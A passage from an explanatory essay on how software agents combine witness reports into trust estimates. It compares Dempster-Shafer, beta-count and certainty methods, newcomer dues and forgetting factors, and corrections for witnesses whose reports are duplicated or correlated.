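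Their alternative is the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, in which a witness divides a belief of 1 into three parts: trustworthy, untrustworthy and undecided. A witness that leans towards trusting the supplier but has some doubt might report 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The undecided 0.2 counts neither for nor against the supplier.

Dempster's rule combines two such reports. Write t for trustworthy, n for untrustworthy and q for undecided, with a number for each witness. The rule multiplies every part of one report by every part of the other. Where one witness believes and the other is undecided, the product goes to the side of the one that believes. Where they contradict each other, the rule discards the product and scales up what remains:

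- contradiction: k = t₁n₂ + n₁t₂
- trustworthy: (t₁t₂ + t₁q₂ + q₁t₂) / (1 − k)
- untrustworthy: (n₁n₂ + n₁q₂ + q₁n₂) / (1 − k)
- undecided: q₁q₂ / (1 − k)

In Yu and Singh's example, one witness assigns 0.8 to trustworthy and leaves 0.2 undecided, and another assigns 0.9 and leaves 0.1. They do not contradict each other, so k is 0. The combined belief that the supplier is trustworthy is 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.98, and 0.02 stays undecided. This is higher than either witness's belief, which makes sense if the question is whether the supplier is the trustworthy sort and the two reports are separate evidence that it is. It would make no sense as a success rate, because two witnesses who each saw a supplier succeed 80% of the time have no reason to conclude that it succeeds 98% of the time.

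Now suppose the witnesses disagree. One reports 0.9 for trustworthy, the other reports 0.9 for untrustworthy, and each leaves 0.1 undecided. The contradiction k is 0.81, so the rule discards 81% of the total. That leaves 0.09 for each side and 0.01 undecided, which become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05 when divided by 0.19. The requester's undecided share is now about half of what each witness reported, even though their accounts conflict.

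Yu and Singh's requester deals with a supplier if its belief in "trustworthy" exceeds its belief in "untrustworthy" by at least a set margin. With any margin above zero, it turns down this supplier, which half the witnesses report as untrustworthy. Yu and Singh also mention a margin of zero as a way to give newcomers a chance, but the requester would then deal with this supplier as readily as with one that nobody has tried.

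A more serious weakness is how they turn records into beliefs. The belief in "trustworthy" is the fraction of a witness's latest responses (at most ten in their simulations) with grades above its upper threshold. A witness with one good transaction therefore has a belief of 1, the same as a witness with ten. In the drawer-runner example, if eight of the kitchen fitter's last ten orders went well, the trading partner and the kitchen fitter each report 0.8 trustworthy and 0.2 untrustworthy, which combine to 0.94 and 0.06. Adding the joiner's belief of 1 raises the combined belief in "trustworthy" to exactly 1. The requester is then fully convinced that a supplier with twelve known failures is trustworthy. If the joiner's one order had gone badly, the requester would have been fully convinced that the supplier was untrustworthy. If one witness has a single success and another a single failure,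 k is 1 and the rule gives no result, because it would have to divide by zero.

The conversion also treats medium quality as unknown quality, an objection Wang and Singh (2006) raise in *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System*. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, a witness that received ten services, each graded 0.3, reports that it is completely undecided, as if it had never met the supplier.

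Wang and Singh also repeat a well-known example against Dempster's rule itself. One doctor gives a patient with a headache 0.79 for meningitis, 0.20 for a brain tumour and 0.01 for neither. Another gives 0.79 for concussion, 0.20 for a tumour and 0.01 for neither. If the 0.01 stands for undecided belief, the rule gives the tumour about 0.73, although both doctors thought it unlikely. This happens because the tumour is the only diagnosis to which both doctors gave any belief.

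Their own method gives the tumour 0.21, but the comparison is not quite fair because they first reduce each doctor's opinion to 0.20 for a tumour, 0.79 for no tumour and 0.01 undecided. Dempster's rule applied to these reduced opinions gives the tumour about 0.06. The example is a good warning about questions with several possible answers, but it has little bearing on a requester that only asks whether a supplier is trustworthy. The two witnesses at 0.9 are a better test of that case.

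### A certainty that falls when the evidence conflicts

Wang and Singh wanted to keep the division into three parts and still have the undecided part grow when witnesses contradict one another. They go back to the counts and the beta curve f(x), and measure how far the curve has moved from the flat line of total ignorance:

c(s, u) = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(x) − 1| dx

The integral adds up the gaps between the curve and the line. Both have an area of 1 beneath them, so the gaps above the line have the same total area as the gaps below it, and the ½ avoids counting that area twice. The result lies between 0 and 1. For the record (1, 0), f(x) = 2x, which is below the line up to x = ½ and above it afterwards. Each gap is a triangle with an area of 0.25, so the certainty is 0.25.

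Wang and Singh justify the measure with the example of a bin of 100 coloured balls. Suppose someone knows that at least 30 are white and at least 20 are black. The share of white balls is between 0.3 and 0.8, and the formula gives a certainty of 0.5, which is the fraction of balls whose colour is known.

They prove that certainty rises with the number of transactions if the proportion of successes stays the same, and that for a given number of transactions, certainty is lowest when successes and failures are equal. Four transactions give a certainty of 0.54 if all succeeded, 0.35 if one failed and 0.29 if two failed. An earlier formula of Jøsang's, the number of transactions divided by that number plus one, gives 0.80 in all three cases.

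Two witnesses with the records (10, 0) and (0, 10) illustrate the difference from Dempster's rule. Each record has a certainty of 0.72 on its own, but the pooled record, (10, 10), has a certainty of 0.56. The requester is therefore less sure after hearing both witnesses than after hearing one.

Wang and Singh get the three parts by dividing the certainty in proportion to successes and failures and leaving the rest undecided. The pooled drawer-runner record (49, 12) has a certainty of 0.76, which splits into 0.61 for trustworthy and 0.15 for untrustworthy, leaving 0.24 undecided. The conversion also works in reverse, because each set of three parts corresponds to exactly one pair of counts. No neat formula is known for finding that pair, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. A requester in a referral network can therefore turn the beliefs it receives back into counts, add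 them and convert the total into a belief.

Wang and Singh tested the measure on five Amazon sellers of a film soundtrack, using each seller's earlier ratings to predict the next one. The measure's errors were smaller than those of Amazon's plain average for all five sellers, for example 0.39 against 0.47 for one and 0.12 against 0.14 for another. This is weak support for the new part of the measure because, as they note, ratings on such sites are overwhelmingly positive, so the test contained little of the conflict that the measure was designed to handle.

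The word "conflict" also covers two situations. Two witnesses may disagree about a supplier, or they may both report equal numbers of successes and failures because the supplier keeps half its contracts. The certainty formula works on the totals, so it treats both cases the same way.

### The same records under each method

| Method | (8, 2), (1, 0) and (40, 10) | (10, 0) and (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
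| Average of separate estimates | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Pooled counts | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Dempster's rule on fractions of good service | 1.00 trustworthy | no answer |
| Pooled counts with certainty | 0.61 trustworthy, 0.15 untrustworthy, 0.24 undecided | 0.28 trustworthy, 0.28 untrustworthy, 0.44 undecided |

Averaging keeps track of how many witnesses there are but not how much each has seen. Pooled counts preserve the amount of evidence, but only if the requester keeps both totals, since an estimate of 0.50 alone could come from twenty transactions or from none. Wang and Singh's three parts include the amount of evidence along with the estimate, and a requester can recover both totals from them.

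Dempster's rule distinguishes doubt from disapproval, which two counts can't do. A witness may be undecided because the service was neither good nor bad, or because the witness couldn't tell. But the rule discards the number of transactions, at least when its inputs are Yu and Singh's fractions. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Evidence-Based Trust in Distributed Agent Systems*, links such beliefs to counts of evidence for questions with more than two possible answers, and proposes a combination rule that accounts for conflict.

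Counting only successes and failures also loses the differences between grades. In *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, Jøsang and Haller compare a service that received ten average ratings with one that received five at the bottom of the scale and five at the top. If each average rating counts as half a success and half a failure, both services end up with five successes and five failures. Jøsang and Haller instead keep a separate count for each grade and use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. On a five-grade scale, the steady service then has a probability of 0.87 of being rated average next time, while the erratic one has a probability of 0.45 for each extreme. A buyer who needs to avoid very bad outcomes would choose the steady service.

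These totals don't show which witness reported what. The records (10, 0) and (0, 10) pool to (10, 10), and so do two records of (5, 5). The two (5, 5) records describe a mediocre supplier. When one witness saw ten successes and the other saw ten failures, the supplier probably treats them differently, or one of them is lying, or they mean different things by a success. The requester can find out which only if it has kept the separate records.

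## When there are few records, or none

A requester that keeps its witnesses' records separate will often find little in them. Many witnesses have dealt with the target only once, and a new supplier has no witnesses. The beta estimate, (s + 1)/(s + u + 2), still gives a number in these cases, so the requester also needs to know how much evidence the estimate is based on.

### The width of the curve

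An estimate of 0.5 can come from an empty record or from (50, 50), and the width of the beta curve tells the two apart. The usual measure of width is the standard deviation. For an estimate m from n transactions it is

√(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)),

which gives 0.29 for the empty record and 0.05 for (50, 50).

The records (9, 1) and (90, 10) have the same success rate, 0.9. Their estimates are 0.83 and 0.89, because the two imaginary transactions in the formula weigh more against ten real ones than against a hundred. Their standard deviations are about 0.10 and 0.03. Suppose the furniture maker can only use a supplier that keeps at least three contracts in four. A supplier with the record (9, 1) has about a 20% chance of falling below that rate, and a supplier with (90, 10) has about a 0.01% chance.

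### When to ask witnesses, and when to stop

Teacy and colleagues turn the width into a rule. The requester chooses a margin of error ε and works out how much of the area under the curve f(x) lies within ε of the estimate m:

confidence = ∫ f(x) dx, from m − ε to m + ε.

The probability that the target's true success rate is within ε of the estimate is the area under the probability curve over that range. For the record (3, 0), meaning three successes and no failures, the curve is 4x³ and the estimate is 0.8. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.6 to 1, and the area is 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87.

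| Record | Estimate | Standard deviation | Confidence with a margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| (1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| (3, 0) | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| (3, 1) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| (8, 2) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| (27, 3) | 0.88 | 0.06 | above 0.99 |
| (50, 50) | 0.50 | 0.05 | above 0.99 |

Even an empty record has a confidence of 0.40, because two fifths of the area under the flat line lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Teacy and colleagues write that more evidence brings higher confidence, which is usually true, but an unexpected outcome can lower confidence when the record is short. For example, one failure after three successes lowers it from 0.87 to 0.72.

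The requester needs to ask witnesses only until its total record reaches the minimum confidence it has set. With a margin of 0.2 and a minimum confidence of 0.95, a record of only good transactions needs eight of them, and a record split evenly between good and bad needs 22. In the hinge market, the first trading partner's (8, 2) falls just short. The kitchen fitter's (19, 1) brings the total to (27, 3), so the requester could have stopped there without asking the shopfitter's agent. If the furniture maker wanted a margin of 0.1, the same thirty transactions would give a confidence of only 0.93, and it would have to keep searching.

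Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, gives an example with the same settings. An agent needs a supplier of web content and has dealt with three, whose records are (9, 14), (3, 0) and (18, 11). The supplier with three successes has the highest estimate, 0.8, but a confidence of only 0.87, so the agent asks three witnesses about it. Their reports of (15, 46), (4, 1) and (3, 0) pool to an estimate of 0.32, so the agent picks the supplier with the record (18, 11) instead.

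In the example, the witness that reported 46 failures is a rival selling the same service, and its report is false. The pooled record still has a confidence above 0.99. The measure depends only on the number of transactions and how they divide into successes and failures, so a liar that invents enough of them raises the requester's confidence in a wrong estimate. In simulations by Teacy and colleagues where half the witnesses lied and the requester had only ten earlier dealings with each, the requester's estimates were for a time worse than if it had asked nobody.

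The rule is also designed to give a precise estimate, which the requester may not need. If the furniture maker only cares whether the supplier keeps more than half its contracts, three successes already make that 94% likely (1 − 0.5⁴). A requester could ask fewer questions by calculating the probability that the success rate is above the lowest it would accept.

### Failures too rare to appear in the record

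A margin of 0.2 is too wide for a requester worried about a rare but expensive failure. If a supplier fails in a fraction p of its orders, the chance that fifty orders in a row go well is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.058. So after fifty successful transactions, a requester that wants 95% confidence can rule out only failure rates above about 6%. By then the beta estimate is 0.98, and the confidence measure is so close to 1 that the requester would see no reason to ask anyone else.

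A data service that gets one answer in fifty wrong has a 36% chance of getting through fifty calls without an error. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the requester needs 299 clean transactions, and to rule out one above 0.1% it needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of clean transactions gives nearly the same limits. Few buyers place 3,000 orders with one supplier, so pooling records from many witnesses should help most in ruling out low failure rates, provided the witnesses would have noticed the failures.

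### How thin real histories are

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 66 million payments that agents made over the x402 protocol between March and August 2026. About 163,000 buyers paid some 50,000 providers, an average of roughly 400 payments per buyer. But in 51.1% of the buyer-provider pairs, the buyer had paid the provider only once. A witness from such a pair can report only (1, 0) or (0, 1). The requester would need eight such witnesses, all satisfied, to reach a confidence of 0.95.

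Even that is generous, because an x402 buyer pays before it receives the service, so a single payment is no evidence of quality. A second payment does suggest that the buyer was satisfied with the first purchase.

Of the 136,646 buyers active in the 90 days to June 21, only 3,656 (2.7%) paid anyone in the following 30 days. Some of the rest were probably trials, or wallets that their owners replaced. A public ledger keeps their payment records, but a referral network needs witnesses that still respond.

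Ramji and colleagues also tested how much payment history a buyer needs to find its next provider through other buyers. For each buyer, they listed the providers used by other buyers that shared at least one provider with it, then checked whether the next new provider the buyer paid was on the list. It was there in 70.5% of cases with 15 days of payments, 83.4% with 30 days and 90.7% with 90 days.

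Longer histories also lengthened the list, from an average of 261 providers to 381. Their best ranking method, which follows payments instead of ratings, ranked the right provider first for 24.7% of buyers with 30 days of history but only 22.8% with 90. The test covered only the 813 buyers that came back and chose a provider that at least two buyers had already paid. The coverage figures therefore apply to the easier cases and exclude providers with a single customer.

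Public ratings are also sparse. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counted 173,473 agents in the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains, and only about a fifth of them had any feedback. The rated agents had an average of 2.0 feedback records on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, including those from suspect reviewers. Only 76 reviewers, who left 387 records each, account for much of the BNB Smart Chain average.

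### A starting estimate for a newcomer

A newcomer has no transaction records for witnesses to report. In Yu and Singh's system, a requester trusts an agent only if its belief that the agent is trustworthy exceeds its disbelief by at least a set margin. For a newcomer, both are zero, so any positive margin excludes all newcomers and a margin of zero admits them all. To tell newcomers apart, the requester needs evidence other than transaction records.

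One source is the requester's own experience of similar agents. In *Trust beyond reputation* (2011), the requester groups the agents it has dealt with by their features and computes an estimate for each group from its past dealings with the members. The estimate for a stranger is the average of the estimates for the groups it belongs to, weighted by each group's share of the requester's transactions. Suppose the furniture maker's agent has placed 20 orders with small metal workshops, 18 of them good, and 30 orders with firms in the north, 21 of them good. The group estimates are 0.86 and 0.69. A new metal workshop in the north gets 0.4 × 0.86 + 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.76.

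The weights here come from the requester's buying habits, which is a weakness. The requester has bought more from northern firms, so a firm's location counts for more than its trade, although trade is probably the better guide to the quality of a hinge.

Teacy's second model, TRAVOS-C, measures how alike a group's members are to decide how much weight to give the group as evidence. The equivalent for the beta estimate is to change the imaginary transactions it starts from. If the members of a group keep about 80% of their contracts and hardly differ from one another, the requester might start with eight imaginary successes and two failures. If the members average 80% but vary widely, it might start with 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure. A newcomer gets 0.8 either way. After five good orders and five bad ones, the estimate is 13/20 = 0.65 for a member of the uniform group and 5.8/11 =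 0.53 for a member of the varied one, which is close to the 0.5 that the member's own record would give.

Grouping works only if an agent can't easily choose its group. Among the ERC-8004 agents, 98,702 had a usable description of what they do, but they shared only 14,530 different texts, and the 50 most common texts covered 77% of the agents. Anyone can copy a successful agent's description for free. A feature that costs money to acquire, such as a machine shop, is better evidence.

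*Internet 3.0* (2025) has the more modest aim of keeping newcomers visible. It ranks agents by usage and performance, and each score includes a fixed share that does not depend on past calls. If that share is 15% and is divided equally among all agents, an agent that nobody has called has a usage score equal to 15% of the average. A buyer may then come across the newcomer, but the score does not predict how it will behave.

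### Why newcomers pay for other agents' new names

A requester can also treat newcomers as a group and learn how trustworthy they tend to be. But some newcomers are agents that have cheated before and taken new names, a practice known as whitewashing. Teacy reports a proposal by Giorgos Zacharia and colleagues to give every unknown agent the lowest possible trust, so that nobody can gain by changing names. He objects that honest newcomers might then never get a chance to prove themselves.

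Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much of this loss is unavoidable. In their model, agents from a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the agents. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

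If names are permanent, agents can keep nearly everyone cooperating by cheating whoever cheated in the last round. If agents can change names freely, one can cheat, collect the payoff of 2 and return under a new name with no record of cheating. Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay dues", meaning that when a newcomer meets an established agent with a good history, the newcomer cooperates and the established agent cheats it with probability q.

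The dues must be just high enough that nobody wants to start again. Cheating another established agent brings 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. The cheat is still around for the next round with probability 1 − α, and it then has to play as a newcomer. If it meets an established agent, it loses 2q on average, because it gets −1 instead of 1 whenever that agent cheats it. If it meets another newcomer, it loses q, because it can no longer collect dues itself. The average loss is (1 − α)2q + αq, or q(2 − α). Setting the gain equal to the expected loss gives

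q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If a tenth of the agents leave after each round (α = 0.1), q is 0.58. A pair in which one agent cheats gets 1 in total instead of 2, so the average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is 0.95 here.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than always mistreating newcomers. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.) Mistreating newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would hardly ever spare them, because in a large population somebody cheats, if only by mistake, in almost every round.

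The dues are milder in practice. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When strangers swapped cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

Some recent proposals for AI agents limit the size of a newcomer's deals instead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would cap the value of transactions with low-trust agents and require someone to oversee their work. By Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, such a slow start is less efficient than dues, because nobody gains from the lost trade, while dues go to the established agents. But their model gives every meeting the same stakes, so it leaves out the main advantage of a cap, which is that it limits how much a dishonest newcomer can steal.

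An entry fee is another way to make a name worth keeping. In *AgentValve*, a new provider can pay a modest fee for enough trust to support small first purchases, and it gains more trust as paying customers leave good feedback. Friedman and Resnick warn that a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor but honest newcomer.

They prefer names that an agent can get only once. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies one name per person for each market, and an encryption technique called a blind signature prevents it from seeing which name it has certified. Agents can then cheat anyone without such a name, and honest newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment at first. The intermediary must be able to recognise a person who applies twice. With software agents, that means identifying the owner, since one owner can run any number of agents.

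### When a good record is worth spending

A cheat can gain more by building a reputation first. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice for markets where an agent can drop its identity. The agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). Each brings in more business when the other is high, so a perfect score from two customers attracts little. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee, or takes part of the money customers have entrusted to it and starts again from a poor position.

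Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on its orders, could run off with half their value, and would have to spend $100 to set itself up again. With $200 of orders in a period, cheating brings nothing after the cost of restarting, while honest work brings $10. With $1,000 of orders, cheating brings $400 and honest work $50. The agent therefore does best to stay honest while it is small, but its temptation to cheat grows as customers trust it with more orders. The $350 difference at $1,000 equals seven periods of honest income, so cheating pays if the agent can win back its old volume of business in fewer than seven periods.

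Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In this example, a deposit of 35% of the value of its orders would cancel the immediate gain from cheating. But the deposit ties up money that an honest agent could use elsewhere, which makes honesty less profitable and can change how much effort the agent puts into its work.

The agent may not even need a new name. If it keeps the old one, it also keeps its long history, so its score falls only slightly under plain pooling. For example, the estimate for a supplier with 500 successes that steals one large payment falls from 0.998 to 0.996.

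### Forgetting old records

Teacy and colleagues assume that an agent's behaviour never changes, and they admit that this is often unsafe. Jøsang and Ismail let old reports fade. Each time a new report arrives, the requester multiplies its running totals by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1 and then adds the new counts:

S ← λS + s, U ← λU + u.

With λ = 1, all reports keep their full weight, and with λ = 0, only the last report counts. The requester needs to store only the two totals, but it must receive the reports in the order the transactions happened.

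Jøsang and Ismail test the forgetting factor λ on an agent with 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the estimate falls to 0.5 only after all 25 bad outcomes. With λ = 0.9 it falls below 0.5 after seven, and with λ = 0.7 after two.

Forgetting old records lets a requester react quickly, but it also limits how much good behaviour can count. However long an agent behaves perfectly, its discounted total of successes never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 3.3 for λ = 0.7. The highest possible estimates are therefore 0.92 and 0.81. Forgetting also interferes with the rule for asking witnesses. With λ = 0.7, confidence in a perfect agent never exceeds 0.88, so a requester that requires at least 0.95 would keep asking witnesses about a supplier it has used for years.

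Yu and Singh's agents forget more abruptly, since they keep only the latest ten responses. In their simulation, one agent earned a good reputation and then cut its rate of answering from 1 to 0.25. An acquaintance that had received ten good answers in a row from this agent would then find three queries in four unanswered, and would count each failure as evidence of untrustworthiness. After about seven more queries, half of the last ten responses would be failures, and the acquaintance would no longer have any reason to prefer this agent. If it had kept a full record of 100 good answers, the failures would have taken about 200 queries to equal the good answers.

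In the simulation, the agent's reputation settled at 0, about where a change of name would have put it.

Forgetting also lets a cheat recover without changing its name. With a window of ten responses, ten good services in a row erase any earlier record. With λ = 0.9, an agent that has only ever cheated needs 38 good transactions to raise its estimate to 0.9. A requester could let failures fade more slowly than successes, but that would give the cheat more reason to change its name.

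## When witnesses' evidence is not independent

Suppose the furniture maker's agent finds three witnesses to a supplier of locks, and each reports the record (8, 2). If they placed thirty separate orders and judged them independently, the requester can add the records. But they may be the purchasing, accounts and warehouse agents of one firm, all reporting the same ten orders. One may have bought the locks and told the other two, which now repeat the figures as their own. Or all three may have bought separately but inspected the locks with the same software, which misses the same fault every time.

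The search procedure doesn't detect any of this. It keeps the requester from questioning the same agent twice, but these are three different agents.

### One record counted three times

If only ten orders took place, the right record is (8, 2), but the requester pools the reports and gets (24, 6).

| | (8, 2) counted once | (8, 2) counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.07 |
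| Confidence with a margin of 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Chance that the true success rate is below 0.6 | 12% | 1% |

Counting copies of the same records hardly changes the estimate, but it makes the requester far too confident in it. A requester that wants a confidence of 0.95 would keep asking witnesses after seeing ten orders. If it counts the copies as new evidence, its confidence passes 0.95 and it stops before reaching a witness that might have had something new to report.

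The estimate stays close to the correct value only while the other evidence agrees with it. If a fourth witness reports (2, 8), the correct total is (10, 10) and the estimate is 0.50. Counting the copies as well makes the total (26, 14) and the estimate 0.64.

Dempster's rule, which merges beliefs instead of counts, reacts more strongly to repeated reports. Suppose a witness assigns 0.8 to "trustworthy" and leaves 0.2 undecided. If the requester hears this report three times, the undecided part shrinks to 0.2³ = 0.008 and the belief in "trustworthy" rises to 0.992. A requester that requires a belief of 0.9 would reject the supplier after hearing the report once and accept it after hearing it twice.

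### Passing on only what an agent has seen

Hearsay distorts estimates more when agents exchange it in both directions. Suppose two agents have each had one good order from the supplier. They swap records, and each adds the other's total to its own. Both now hold (2, 0), which is correct. If they do this again, both hold (4, 0), and after five swaps in total both hold (32, 0). Each agent's estimate is then 0.97, although two good orders justify only 0.75.

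Yu and Singh prevent this by requiring agents to report only on their own dealings. An agent uses its total belief, which also includes witnesses' reports, to make its own decisions but never passes it on. Under this rule, the two agents above would keep reporting (1, 0) however often they were asked.

The rule keeps some information from the requester. Yu and Singh replied in 2002 that a requester can, in principle, get the evidence behind a total belief from the original witnesses. But witnesses in their system give no referrals, so the requester may never learn who the original witnesses were.

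The rule also relies on every agent obeying it, which the requester can't check. An agent that has only heard about late deliveries can report them as its own experience. The three agents of one firm can obey the rule and still report the same ten orders. Hearsay can also bias an honest record, since a joiner who has heard that a supplier is careless may inspect the next delivery more closely and find a scratch it would otherwise have missed.

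Where payments are public, a witness could attach proof of payment to its report. The proof would show that the witness had bought something, and would reveal when two reports concerned the same purchase. But *AgentValve* cites a finding that feedback in the ERC-8004 registries rarely comes with any declared evidence of an interaction, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that the next version of the standard require it. The registries' built-in summary is a plain mean, so repeated ratings from one wallet all count. If one customer rates an agent 20 and another rates it 100 ten times, the mean is 93, whereas with one rating per customer it would be 60.

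Some recent designs deliberately let agents mix what they have heard into their own opinions. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents form opinions of one another and repeatedly average them with their neighbours'. Agents with these reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, while agents without them all ended up cheating. Averaging can't inflate a count as adding does, but it gives more weight to the opinions of well-connected agents. If three agents stand in a line and each keeps averaging its own opinion equally with its neighbours', the middle agent's first opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the opinion they converge on, and the others' have 2/7 each. A rough common opinion may be enough to discourage cheating, but it is less useful to a requester that needs to know how many transactions an opinion is based on.

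### Records that overlap

In *An Investigation into Trust & Reputation for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations*, Teacy (2005) writes that it would be ideal to apply the estimate to the union of the witnesses' data, in which each transaction appears once. Sending all the data would take too many resources, so witnesses send counts, but counts don't show which transactions the witnesses have in common. Teacy assumed that the witnesses' data never overlap. He noted that witnesses could state the overlap or the requester could estimate it, but he left both methods for others to work out.

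A requester who doesn't know how much the reports overlap can still put limits on the combined total. The trading partner in the hinge market reported (8, 2) and the kitchen fitter reported (19, 1). If they share no orders, the total is (27, 3). If they share as many as possible, it is (19, 2), the larger number of successes and the larger number of failures from the two reports. The estimate is about 0.87 in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.07, so the overlap matters little here. With twenty similar records, the two limits would be very far apart.

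Teacy's colleagues at Southampton worked on this problem with researchers at Oxford. In *Rumours and Reputation* (2007), Reece, Rogers and colleagues considered agents that add to totals as they pass them along, a practice that people who combine sensor data call "data incest". They raised three objections to the obvious remedy of labelling every record with its source: firms may not want identifiable records of their purchases passed around a market, the messages grow with every agent that adds to them, and an open system may have no agreed names for its members.

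Their own remedy needs no labels. Each agent splits its counts into a private part, which it has never told anyone, and a shared part, which it has sent or received. It sends both parts separately and then moves its private counts to its shared ones. The receiver adds the sender's private counts to whichever shared part is larger, its own or the sender's. It discards the smaller shared part instead of adding it, because the two may contain the same transactions.

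Suppose the trading partner's agent has (8, 2), the kitchen fitter's agent has (19, 1) and a joiner's agent has (5, 0), all private. The trading partner's agent tells the other two its record, so the fitter's agent now holds (19, 1) private and (8, 2) shared, and the joiner's agent holds (5, 0) private and (8, 2) shared. When the fitter's agent reports both its records to the joiner's agent, the joiner's agent keeps one copy of the shared (8, 2) and adds the two private records, (19, 1) and (5, 0), to get the correct total of (32, 3). If it had added everything it was told, it would have counted (8, 2) twice and got (40, 5).

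Reece and colleagues simulated networks of ten agents that repeatedly reported to their neighbours. When the agents added whatever they heard, their apparent information kept growing and soon exceeded what a central body with every record would have had. When they reported only their own dealings, they learned nothing after the first round. Splitting information into private and shared parts gave them more information than the local reports did but less than the central body would have had, without counting anything twice.

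However, this method can make an agent lose its own experience. Once the trading partner has told others about its ten orders, they belong to its shared part. If a shopfitter's agent then sends it a larger shared part gathered elsewhere, the trading partner discards its smaller one, including its own orders. The method also depends on agents sorting their counts honestly, because double counting returns if an agent reports shared counts as private.

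A requester in a referral network needs this method less because it questions each witness directly and knows which record came from whom. But it doesn't know what the witnesses have told one another.

### Choosing witnesses by their social ties

In *Reputation and social network analysis in multi-agent systems*, Sabater and Sierra (2002) use the ties between witnesses to decide whom to ask. Their trust model, ReGreT, gives the requester a sociogram, a map of which agents trade, cooperate or compete with one another. Sabater's reason, given in a longer account, is that witnesses' opinions may rest on the same events, or that the witnesses may share so much information that they come to think alike. The requester can't see these events, but it may be able to see which witnesses talk to each other.

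ReGreT divides the witnesses into clusters that have no ties to one another. From each cluster it picks the agents whose removal would split the cluster. If there are none, it picks the member with the most ties. So if the lock supplier's customers are eight joiners in a buying group and two shopfitters with no ties to the joiners or to each other, the requester might ask one joiner and both shopfitters.

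Yu and Singh forbid hearsay, but Sabater's ReGreT allows a witness's opinion to draw on what other agents have told it. The requester treats the answer of a cluster's best-connected member, which has probably heard the most, as the view of the whole cluster. This works well if the eight joiners share one opinion. If each has placed twenty orders of its own, it works badly because the requester ignores seven independent records.

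Sabater also assumes that the requester already has the sociogram and doesn't say how to build one. A referral search provides a rough substitute, since the TrustNet records who referred the requester to whom. Two witnesses that B named are more likely to know each other than two that the requester reached through different neighbours. But they may never have met, and B may have named them because they are the two largest buyers.

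### How many independent reports a group is worth

Instead of dropping witnesses, a requester can ask all of them and count them for less. Suppose n witnesses each report a success rate, and each report has an error with variance σ². Every pair of errors has the same correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the reports then has the variance

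(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

An average of m independent reports has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For twenty reports with a correlation of 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about 3.

| Reports | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
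| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many witnesses the requester asks, their combined evidence is never worth more than that of 1/r independent witnesses. To correct for this, the requester multiplies the pooled counts by m/n. For example, twenty reports of (8, 2) add up to (160, 40), which has a standard deviation of 0.03. With r = 0.3, the scaled total is about (24, 6), which has a standard deviation of 0.07.

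The formula assumes that all reports are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold in a market where eight of ten witnesses belong to one buying group. Reports also need discounting only when their errors are correlated. Honest witnesses to an excellent supplier will all praise it, and that agreement is no reason to discount them.

Witnesses' errors become more correlated as their records get longer. Suppose a supplier keeps 80% of its contracts and all the witnesses use the same inspection software, which pushes their reported rates up or down together by about 0.08. With ten orders each, chance moves each witness's rate by about another 0.13, so r is about 0.29 and twenty witnesses are worth about 3 independent ones. With a hundred orders each, chance accounts for only 0.04, r is 0.8, and twenty witnesses are worth about 1.2. The tenfold increase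 in orders reduces the error of the average only from 0.085 to 0.080, because it does not reduce the error from the shared software.

A requester can estimate r from suppliers that it asked about and later dealt with. It needs a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for pairs of AI models. If two witnesses are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

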